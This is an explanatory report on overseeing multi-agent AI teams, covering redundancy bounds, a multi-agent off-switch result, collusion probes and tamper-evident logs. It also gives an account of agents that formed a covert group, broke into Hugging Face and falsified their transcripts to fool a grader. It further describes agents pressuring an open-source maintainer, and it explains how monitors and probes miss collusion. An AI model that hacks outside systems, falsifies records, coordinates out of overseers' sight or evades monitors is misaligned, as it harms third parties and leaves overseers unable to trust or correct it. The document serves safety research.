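*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* calls a system k-sparse observable if its state can still be determined after any k sensors are removed. Recovering the state exactly when an attacker controls up to k sensors requires the system to be 2k-sparse observable. If each sensor can measure the whole state by itself, this requires at least 2k + 1 sensors.

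An example with witnesses explains the factor of two. Suppose two witnesses say that the payments coder repaired the refund fault and two say that it rewrote the test. If up to two of the four may be lying, the overseer can't tell which pair to believe. A fifth witness would settle it if there were still at most two liars, because at least three of the five would be honest. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) makes the general point that once an attacker controls half the sensors, different states can produce the same measurements. The overseer met this problem earlier, when a repair and a rewritten test gave her the same evidence.

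Some witnesses may also fail to answer. An agent might run out of budget, or its log might be missing. Let n be the number of witnesses, f the most that may lie and m the most that may stay silent. In the worst case n − m witnesses answer, and f of those answers are false. The honest answers outnumber the false ones only if n − m − f is greater than f, which gives

n ≥ 2f + m + 1

With one possible liar and one possible silent witness, the overseer needs four witnesses. If she only wants to know that something is wrong, n ≥ f + m + 1 is enough, because at least one honest witness will answer and contradict any false story. She would then need only three witnesses, but would still have to find out which of them was telling the truth.

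Many firms instead ask agents to report only when they see a problem, so silence counts as a vote that all is well. A witness that fails to report then does as much damage as one that lies, and the requirement rises to n ≥ 2(f + m) + 1, or five witnesses in the same example. If every witness must answer either way, the overseer needs one fewer witness for each that may go silent.

All of this depends on assumptions that are easier to defend for sensors than for agents. *Fast state estimation under sensor attacks* (2020) allows attacked sensors to report any values, so their false reports may be perfectly coordinated. But it requires a known upper limit on how many sensors an attacker controls, and assumes that the attacked sensors stay the same over time. Its exact results also assume that measurements have no noise, whereas an honest agent can misremember or misread a file, and a majority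 vote would then count it among the liars.

The formula also counts only witnesses that saw the event. The clinic has five agents, but perhaps only the payments coder and the reviewer looked at the refund test. Then n is 2, which is too few to outvote even one liar. The planner and the other coders add no independent evidence if they are repeating what the payments coder told them. This is one way limited visibility and dishonest agents make each other worse. When agents see less of each other's work, each event has fewer witnesses, and fewer liars are needed to defeat them.

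### Copies of one model

The agents in a team often share the same underlying model, so whatever makes one of them lie may make the others lie too. An overseer therefore may not be able to assume a limit on the number of liars. That assumption makes sense when each liar has to be corrupted separately, as when an engineer argues that an attacker would have to break into sensors one by one and could manage only two before someone noticed.

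Suppose that each of five witnesses gives a false answer 10% of the time. If the false answers are independent, a majority of the witnesses is wrong in only about 0.9% of cases. With 11 witnesses, this falls to about 0.03%. But if all the witnesses respond to the same cause in the same way, they are either all right or all wrong. The majority then fails 10% of the time, and adding more witnesses like these doesn't help. In the formula, f (the number of witnesses who are wrong) is 0 in most cases and n (the total number) in the rest, so no fixed limit below n is safe.

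Real copies fall between these extremes because they have different roles, see different files and produce partly random text. The overseer would need to know how strongly their failures are correlated, which is hard to learn from days when nothing goes wrong. Coordination detectors, or payments that make coordination unprofitable, might reduce the number of liars, but she might still not know the upper limit on that number.

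Anderson describes two ways in which agents might turn against their overseer together. An idea or habit could spread through their messages, or they could all encounter the same thing in a shared environment, such as a file in the company's codebase, and respond to it in the same way. The second way requires no communication between the agents, so a monitor that reads only their messages would miss it. Neither way requires an agent with a lasting secret goal, so Anderson argues that safety cases based on the absence of such goals would not cover these sudden failures.

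His evidence is still thin. He draws mainly on the attack on Hugging Face, where agents cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue. But the agents that found one another there may already have been looking for ways to cheat, in which case the group encouraged a tendency they already shared. He also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that the spread of bad behaviour between agents is currently easy to reduce, although he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

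He advises using a different model as the monitor, preferably from a different family. For the clinic's overseer, a reviewer from another developer would be more useful than three extra copies of the coders' model. It would still share some training data and blind spots with the coders, so it would not be fully independent.

### Agents that would each wait for approval

An overseer who cannot tell which of her agents to believe may still hope to stop them all. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets humans intervene, correct it or switch it off. But in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that a team need not be corrigible even if every agent in it is.

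*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a single agent that is unsure whether a human would want it to take a certain action. The agent can act at once, switch itself off or wait for the human to decide. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives, because she will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. An unsure agent therefore has a reason to let her decide.

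That reason weakens if she makes mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues describe the agent's estimate of the action's value by a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the human's tendency to err by a number β. They prove that the agent prefers to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

So an agent waits when its uncertainty is large compared with both its confidence and the human's unreliability. If σ and β are both 1, it waits as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. A human with β equal to 1 is fairly erratic, choosing an option worth 1 over an option worth nothing about 73% of the time.

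Now suppose two agents each control one advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with σ and β equal to 1. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, and the result is worth 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. With the other agent switched off, each agent values waiting at 0.49 and launching at 0.48, so it prefers to wait and is corrigible by the single-agent test.

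The table shows what happens when both agents are running. In each cell, the first number is the result agent 1 expects and the second is the result agent 2 expects.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

In both columns, agent 1 does better by launching. Agent 2 would wait if agent 1 did, but agent 1 will launch, so agent 2 launches too, expecting 0.10 rather than 0.03. Switching off is worse for each agent in all these cases. Both therefore bypass the manager, although each would expect a better result if both waited.

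The agents launch instead of waiting because waiting gives the manager another way to make a mistake. If agent 1 waits, the manager might run only campaign 2, which agent 1 thinks would lose money. Launching campaign 1 rules that out. Neither agent is selfish in the usual sense, since both receive the same profit as the firm. But they disagree about which campaign is good, and neither fully trusts the manager to judge correctly. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting would never be worse than launching.

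Although 0.48 is close to the limit of 0.5, the example holds by a wide margin once the other agent is launching. The relevant quantity is then what an agent's own campaign adds to the joint result. For agent 1, that is 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns. This amount has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the limit for waiting is 0.16, and agent 1's mean is far above it.

Agrawal and colleagues also find that agents that are corrigible alone stay corrigible together, however many there are, if the joint value is the sum of their separate values. A small departure from that sum can be enough to make them stop being corrigible. An agent that values its own action at 0.4 would wait, but if its action and another agent's together bring a bonus of 0.15, its contribution rises to 0.55 and it acts. Much of the clinic's software is worth more in combination. For instance,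 a calendar that takes payments is worth more than a calendar and a separate payments page.

The model's two agents choose at the same moment, can't talk to each other and don't change their beliefs, while agents in an AI organisation communicate by definition. Agrawal and colleagues say communication could help agents agree to wait, or give them a new way to mislead each other. The agents in the example can launch a campaign despite the manager's switch, and their preference would matter much less if she controlled the only means of launching. The result shows that testing agents for corrigibility one at a time is not enough in principle, but it gives no estimate of how often real teams would fail, because no language models took part.

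An example in an earlier version of the paper depends more on expectations. Two rival nations each run an AI system that responds to cyberattacks. If both systems wait for human approval, each nation gets 6 points, and if both act without it, each gets 3. If only one system acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes. Whether the humans keep control therefore depends on what the systems expect of each other.

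Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment that brings real models somewhat closer to this situation. Several Claude agents shared a codebase, but each was told to convert it to a different programming language. The agents tried to stop one another and sometimes escalated to sabotage with self-copying malware. The experiment shows that agents built from the same family of models can act against one another when their instructions differ slightly, even though each is doing the job it was given. It doesn't confirm the off-switch result, because it tested conflict between agents rather than deference to a human. Anderson suggests that training agents to resist pressure from others could make them hold more tightly to their current goal and accept correction less readily, while training them to cooperate could make them too willing to follow a group.

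## What happened when OpenAI's agents coordinated out of sight in July 2026?

Researchers assembled the teams in the experiments so far, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart formed a group on their own. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20, a week after it ended.

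Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI published a technical report, and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, published an investigation with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. OpenAI set the period under study as June 26 to July 13, but the investigators focused on the days from July 7 onward, and nearly all their data came from those days. They did not assess how OpenAI had handled its warnings, so the information on that comes mainly from OpenAI's own account.

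### How isolated agents found one another

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through one specified flaw. An agent proves it got in by retrieving a string of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 95% of those later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

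Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. On average, each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others.

Agents that got stuck looked for another way to pass. Many tried Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. It did not keep its users' activity separate, so they noticed traces of other agents. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for ideas there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used Artifactory as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

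### Who did what

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator. Greenblatt and his co-investigators estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to it. The coordinator divided the search for a general way to cheat into three projects: replacing the target software with a weaker version, altering the agents' transcripts, and interfering with the grading.

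The agents also developed rules for working together. They claimed ownership of jobs, put holds on shared resources and gave one another time to object. In one case, the agent in charge of a shared file went silent. Another agent looked up how long others had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and took over when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked it. The rules worked less well in a second case, where an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier step, heard none and went ahead.

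Some experiments required an agent to put its own task at risk. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed their own runs, but the other agents could still use what the volunteers had learned. The investigators think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's results, even if it had run for a very long time.

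The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, it found a flaw in how the company's servers processed datasets, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon, one of them began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one worker process to having administrative access across several groups of machines. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

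Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI had received warnings since May. The table sets what reached the company beside what the agents were doing.

| Date | What the agents were doing | What reached OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
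| May 12–26 | Leaving notes for one another during training, then reaching the internet | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Taking administrator control of Artifactory | A security tool flagged scanning of the network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and an improvised message board, but advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloading Artifactory | The service failed, and responders found the takeover. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board |
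| July 8–13 | Building a new board and attacking Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no alert from these days |
| July 16–17 | Still active on OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face announced a breach. OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | Breaking further into OpenAI's systems | A security alert, then credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced |

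Axios concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The people at the company who had some of the necessary evidence didn't recognise its importance or pass it on. Anderson writes that OpenAI cleared the first message board without detecting it, but OpenAI reports that its responders had identified the board nine days before the rebuild. By OpenAI's account, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the board or see why communication between agents mattered.

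They therefore fixed the vulnerability without dealing with the behaviour. The research model had been in training while the first board existed, and its agents built a new board the day after testing resumed.

The security alerts came from side effects such as network scanning, an outage and unusual requests to internal systems, and none came from reading what the agents wrote. OpenAI needed another company's records to work out what its agents had done.

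Anderson says in a footnote that OpenAI "intentionally disabled monitoring systems" for these evaluations. OpenAI's report supports a narrower claim. The company switched off the classifiers that detect and block dangerous hacking requests in its products, because it can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses. The agents also ran without the instructions and the automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its commercial coding tool. Network security monitoring stayed on. Separately, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on coding agents that its staff used, and had not yet extended it to research runs like these.

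OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the company was judging its own system after it knew what to look for. OpenAI also says its product classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. This is less reassuring, because the assigned task was hacking, so a flag on hacking would not have distinguished agents taking the test from agents attacking a company.

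### Why attack Hugging Face?

The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) gave in July, was that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI still describes an attempt to steal solutions, but Greenblatt and his co-investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked.

The investigators had an AI classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 cited helping their peers, with some agents citing several reasons. The AI also assigned each agent one main motive, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had little time to check these labels, and they say these two motives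 were often hard to tell apart.

The order of events is better evidence. Within hours of the board's first message, the agents had worked out how to compute any task's flag, the string they were supposed to submit, so they had little need to steal it.

The agents held back because they had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI ran no such check. As far as the investigators understand, an agent could have scored perfectly by submitting the computed flag.

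In the notation of the first section, O determines what the evaluator sees. The agents were responding to their guess about O, written Ô. When grading, the evaluator saw only the submitted flag, but the agents guessed that it saw the whole transcript. Much of the group's work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to satisfy an evaluator with that view.

The prospect of inspection made the simplest cheat less attractive to the agents, but it also gave them a reason to tamper with the record. The clinic's overseer could face the same trade-off. If she tells her coders that somebody will read the test logs, they may rewrite fewer tests, but they would also gain more from faking a convincing log. Whether she is better off overall depends largely on whether they can alter the log.

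### The altered transcripts

The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or around half under looser criteria. At least 96 agents, or about 7%, falsified parts of their transcripts so that they showed an action or a result that had not occurred.

Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. They saw no agent fake a successful solution with a false entry or manage to remove an earlier entry. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher than 7%, because their automated search missed some cases they already knew about. They also can't rule out subtler falsification, which would be harder to find.

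A reader of the full record could have seen the tampering coming, even if some later entries were false, because an agent had to prepare before it could falsify anything and the preparation showed in its transcript. The agents also discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. The investigators aren't sure why, but they suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about it because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning.

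OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But Greenblatt and his co-investigators report altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The graders and monitors may use a separate record, in which case OpenAI has a clean copy to compare with the altered one. Otherwise, the two accounts contradict each other.

According to both accounts, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely thought about deceiving people. The clearest exceptions involved Hugging Face, where agents gave malicious code changes harmless-sounding descriptions. Their focus on the scorer is mildly reassuring about their motives, but it helps an overseer less, because a transcript falsified for a machine will also mislead a person who reads it.

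The investigators also had trouble seeing everything, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These reviewers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One reviewer failed to make clear that a code change was malicious and deceptive.

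The choice of transcripts also affected what the investigators found. An initial selection of about 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators did not learn that agents had successfully falsified records until their third visit to OpenAI, when they had a nearly complete set of transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification.

### The agents that held back

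Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this in its reasoning, then decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already doing it.

A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and took no part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A peer vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the agent dropped the idea. The group's rules could therefore restrain an agent, at least when it asked first and another agent objected.

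In the transcripts they had, the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human. Only three to six considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. One agent that came across a private key called for urgent containment, but it sent the message to the board rather than to a human.

An overseer who relied on witnesses to report the coordination would have had over a thousand of them, but as far as anyone has found, none reported it.

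### Did the group have aims of its own?

The group had roles, communication and a common goal, so it resembled an AI organisation, except that no deployer had set it up or chosen its goal. Anderson suggests that contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or that the group may itself count as an agent, one that was less aligned than its members.

Some evidence supports treating the group as an agent. Members wrote about helping "the collective" and accepted its assignments, sometimes to their own disadvantage. One agreed to end its run for an experiment when others urged it to, although it had a very large budget left. The group's work also outlasted its members. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access.

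But many agents pursuing their own scores could produce much of the same behaviour. Each stuck agent already needed a way past the scorer, which was also the group's common goal. The agents that made sacrifices often had little to lose. Those that had seen a computed flag believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and the one with the large budget reasoned that its own prospects were already close to zero. Another agent cancelled a risky experiment because the danger to its own task outweighed the likely benefit to the others.

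Score-seeking doesn't fully explain the coordination, because agents often shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and the investigators saw little sign of free-riding. OpenAI points to training, which had taught its models to work with other agents through an official tool. Some then learned to collaborate through improvised channels when the tool was off, and training sometimes rewarded this. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

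The most likely explanation is that individual agents were trying to pass their tests and had also learned to cooperate with any other agents they found. This doesn't require the group to have had an aim of its own. It also fits the way the agents' interest in Hugging Face faded when the attack revealed little about the scorer, although the sudden loss of so many agents contributed too. The investigators warn that their AI reviewers may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated and described the agents' motives too charitably, so the question remains open.

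### A second case at the UK AI Security Institute

Anderson describes a related case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made public on August 4. During the institute's cybersecurity tests, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories. They also used accounts that other agents had created on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model tried to attack real software by pressuring the maintainer of an open-source project.

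Anderson considers this less serious than the OpenAI incident, and he doesn't say how many agents took part. But it involved another developer's model and another organisation's tests, so a quirk of OpenAI's research model can't explain both cases. He suspects that Anthropic trains its agents to work together in a similar way, but says this needs confirmation.

### How far one incident can be generalised

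The Hugging Face attack proves that a large group of agents can form without permission, divide up work and falsify parts of its own record, but we can't tell from it how often this would happen elsewhere. OpenAI calls it an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from peers that drew agents away from their goal. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its products could cut a model's tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That result is encouraging, but we can't infer from it what a group would do once its members had found one another.

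The investigators' transcripts came almost entirely from agents that had used the board or shown signs of the intrusion, so the 7% that falsified records are a share of that group, not of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. For estimating how often such groups form, the 700 attackers are closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones, because they read the same messages and copied one another's methods. And since nobody ran the same agents without a message board, we can't tell from the incident how much the group changed each member's behaviour.

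Some of the conditions were fairly ordinary, though. OpenAI says it can't ensure every training problem is solvable as intended, and many companies give their agents shared services. The first message board in May began when an agent in a training run, not a hacking test, needed a missing protein database file and left a note asking whether any other agent had it.

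## Which records and detectors can an overseer rely on?

An overseer who cannot watch her agents has to rely on the evidence they leave behind. She needs records that nobody has altered and a way to find the few that matter.

### A log that exposes later changes

A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A tamper-evident log uses such a function to tie each entry to the ones before it. Write e₁, e₂ and e₃ for the first three entries in the clinic team's log and H for the hash function. The logging program computes

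h₁ = H(e₁)

h₂ = H(e₂, h₁)

h₃ = H(e₃, h₂)

and stores each hash beside its entry. Suppose e₂ records that the payments coder edited the refund test, and the coder later changes the entry to say that it only ran the test. Anyone who recomputes the second hash will get something other than h₂. If the coder replaces h₂ as well, h₃ no longer fits, so the coder has to recompute every hash up to the end of the log.

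A coder with write access to the log could change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes in moments. The log therefore has to be on a machine the agents can't write to, and a separate program has to add the entries. The program can also copy the latest hash every few minutes to a place that only the overseer controls. The overseer can use that copy to check every entry up to that point, because if any had been altered, deleted or reordered, the recalculated hash wouldn't match. Entries added since the last copy don't have this protection yet.

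The chain protects an entry only after someone has written it. If the coder reports a test run that never took place, the log preserves the false report. It would also have preserved the false results that some agents put into their transcripts in July 2026. The overseer can reduce this problem by having the program that executes the coder's commands write the entries, so that the coder can't invent a test run. The coder could still run a command that just prints "all tests passed", but the log would show that command.

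Omissions are harder to detect. Numbering the entries reveals when one is missing, but not when an event was never logged. If two coders exchange notes through a shared file and nothing records who opened it, every hash in the chain will still be correct. To notice such gaps, the overseer needs a second record from a system the agents don't control, such as the payment company's list of refunds.

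### Which agent caused the failure?

Even a complete and accurate log doesn't show which agent was at fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could identify that agent. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the agent responsible and the decisive step in each log. The decisive step is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed.

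Zhang and colleagues tested methods for finding which agent caused a failure and at which step. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing. They used models from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well do better. But the failures were ordinary mistakes, and no agent was trying to shift the blame.

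The definition also requires an answer where there may not be a good one. In the clinic's clash over time zones, correcting either coder's work would fix the emails, and the calendar coder gets the blame under the rule only because it went first. To prevent the next clash, an overseer would do better to look at the planner's tickets, which never mentioned time zones.

### Measuring what a coalition gained

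Tracing starts from a known failure, but collusion may not cause one, because a few agents can serve themselves while the job still gets done. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) look for this kind of collusion in *COLOSSEUM* by comparing what a group of agents did with what cooperation would have achieved. They use tasks in which a formula gives the value of every combination of choices. In one task, agents with different skills divide up software tickets, much as the clinic's coders do.

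Their basic measure is regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. If F gives the value of the agents' joint choices x, and x* is the best possible combination, the team's regret is

F(x*) − F(x)

An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while the others made the same choices. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it.

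Suppose the calendar and payments coders privately agree on which tickets they want, then persuade the reminder coder to take one it is bad at, although a more suitable ticket is free. If the reminder coder could have earned 4 more points and the other two could not have done better, the coalition advantage is 4. An innocent mix-up could produce the same number, so Nakamura and colleagues compare each team with a team without a private channel.

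An overseer that tracked only the team's regret would miss some coalitions. In a hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually gained an advantage while the hospital as a whole did about as well as with honest agents. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer ways to help themselves and were less successful. An overseer with little time should probably watch the agents that control what the others need.

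Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether models collude when nobody asks them to. In tests of 19 models, they gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting a use for it. An AI judge rated the conversations from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. Ratings averaged 0.51 higher than for teams with only a public channel (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage was 0.31 higher, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the private channel had no reliable effect on what the agents did.

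The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that most models showed a propensity to collude. For actions, the evidence is that advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as chance would produce. The change in talk could also have an innocent explanation. In one of the paper's own examples of unprompted collusion, an agent claims a job and suggests that its partner avoid duplicating it. A longer test of GPT-4.1-mini found a gain in advantage, but Nakamura and colleagues chose that model because its first result was high, and they call the finding exploratory. They also can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having another channel.

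When the researchers told agents to collude, some planned to do so in their messages but then took ordinary actions. An overseer who judged agents by their messages would punish a team that had done no harm, though she might reasonably want to know about the plan.

The method would be hard to use on the clinic team because nobody has a formula for what each division of the tickets is worth, and because the method assumes that the auditor already knows who belongs to the coalition. Five agents can form 25 coalitions of two to four members. If the overseer tested all of them, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would get an average of 1.25 false alarms per job even when every agent was honest.

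### Reading several agents' activations together

Colluding agents might say nothing incriminating and still differ from honest agents in their internal activations. Researchers look for such differences with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) applies a probe to every agent in a group and combines the scores.

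They trained the probes on committees of four agents that voted between two options. In half the runs, two of the agents had instructions to push through the worse option, and a private channel in which to plan. From the activations of colluding and honest agents, the researchers computed a direction d that best separates the two. An agent with activations z then gets the score

s = z · d

and a higher score means that it looks more like a colluder. One way to combine four scores is to take the highest. Another is to subtract the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two.

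If two colluders score 2.1 and 1.9 and two honest agents score 0.2 and 0.0, the highest score is 2.1, and the average of the top two is 1.9 above the average of the bottom two. If there is no collusion but one honest agent has an odd score, giving 2.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0, the highest score is still 2.1 but the difference between the averages falls to 1.1. The pairwise method is therefore better at telling collusion from a single odd score, but it requires knowing that there are two colluders. Rose and colleagues found that none of their five methods was best across all tasks, and their theory gives no reason to expect that any method would be.

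Blackjack was the hardest test for transcript readers. One agent counted cards and passed the count to a partner through harmless-looking table talk, using a code the two had invented beforehand. The partner used the count to adjust its bets. Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs from the transcripts, even after the researchers had shown it examples from the committee task. The probes had not been trained on card games either, but on each of four open-weight models the best way of combining them scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen colluding run higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

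The result for the best method may overstate what an overseer can expect, because she has to pick her method before she knows which one will work. Probes trained on agents instructed to collude were also less successful at detecting collusion that arose without instructions. In one test of such uninstructed collusion, built by other researchers, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes. An overseer most needs a probe in these cases because she can rarely detect the collusion by reading what the agents write.

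### How a test can flatter the detector

In the committee task, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, even if it couldn't tell whether the agent meant to follow it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. They ran 2,500 committee episodes, with three to eight agents per committee, and 1,476 code-review episodes.

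| Test | Easy version | AUROC | Stricter version | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The published type of probe | Colluders against honest agents | Close to 1 | Colluders against refusers | 0.46 |
| A probe trained to tell colluders from refusers | Instruction still in the agents' context | 1.00 | Instruction removed | 0.61 |
| A rule that looks only at votes | After the vote | 0.990 | Before the vote | Detects nothing |

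The published type of probe did no better than guessing at telling colluders from refusers. Another published detector, which flags agents whose internal state drifts from normal, did little better. Mohsin and Rahman's version of it flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. An overseer who relied on either method would accuse agents that had refused to collude.

The rule that looks only at votes shows why the timing matters. Once the committee has voted, the outcome is part of the data, and a detector can score almost perfectly by noticing that the colluders' option won votes. A similar problem arises if researchers count only successful collusion, because the vote then determines which episodes are positive. Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every attempt, including those that fail, before the vote. This is also closer to what an overseer needs. If the clinic's coders agree to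 hide the refund fault, she wants to know before the reviewer decides on the release, even if the reviewer would have stopped them.

Comparisons with monitors that read only text can mislead as well. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. The best reader of public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught 5% of the attempts at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of honest episodes. The text contained little to find, so a probe could beat a text monitor on such a task without being good. The problem may begin before any plan exists, since Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Else Is In?* that some agents can find willing partners in public discussion while monitors mostly fail to notice.

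Some of the evidence for probes survived the stricter tests. When agents with identical instructions could choose freely whether to collude, a probe trained on their choices reached an AUROC of 0.73 with the instruction removed, which suggests that the activations carry some trace of the decision. The probe was still a weak alarm, catching 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. In another test, which was preregistered, the researchers trained the collusive goal into the model's weights and did not mention collusion in any prompt. The probes separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, though Mohsin and Rahman warn that the probes may have detected some other trace of the training.

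Their benchmark doesn't include card games, so it doesn't overturn the blackjack result. But the blackjack experiment has the same design weakness, because only the two colluders had a secret scheme in their context. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not instructed to collude, so a probe would have had no such instruction to detect.

An agent might also adapt to the probe. Das and colleagues (2026) told colluders that a probe was watching them. According to both Rose and colleagues and Mohsin and Rahman, the AUROC hardly changed, but the probe caught far fewer colluders at a fixed threshold. This can happen if all the scores fall together, so that colluders still score above honest agents but many drop below the threshold. The overseer would have to reset the threshold, which requires recent examples of agents that she knows to be honest.

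### A million transcripts

If misconduct is rare, even a good detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a firm has 1,000,000 transcripts, 100 of which show misconduct, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need about 42 weeks of full-time work to check them all.

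| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Two independent detectors like the one in the top row, both must agree | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Catches 5%, wrongly flags 0.001% | 5 | 10 | 33% |

Requiring two detectors to agree may reduce false alarms much less than it does in theory, because both may flag the same innocent transcripts, such as those of agents discussing fraud while writing a fraud filter. If they do, the number of false alarms stays much higher than 100.

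The strict detector in the bottom row misses 95 of the 100 bad transcripts, but it may be the best choice if all 100 come from one group of agents, because the overseer then needs only one true alarm to start an investigation. If the detector's misses are independent, her chance of getting at least one true alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The misses may not be independent if the agents copy one another. The strict detector would be a poor choice for 100 unrelated incidents.

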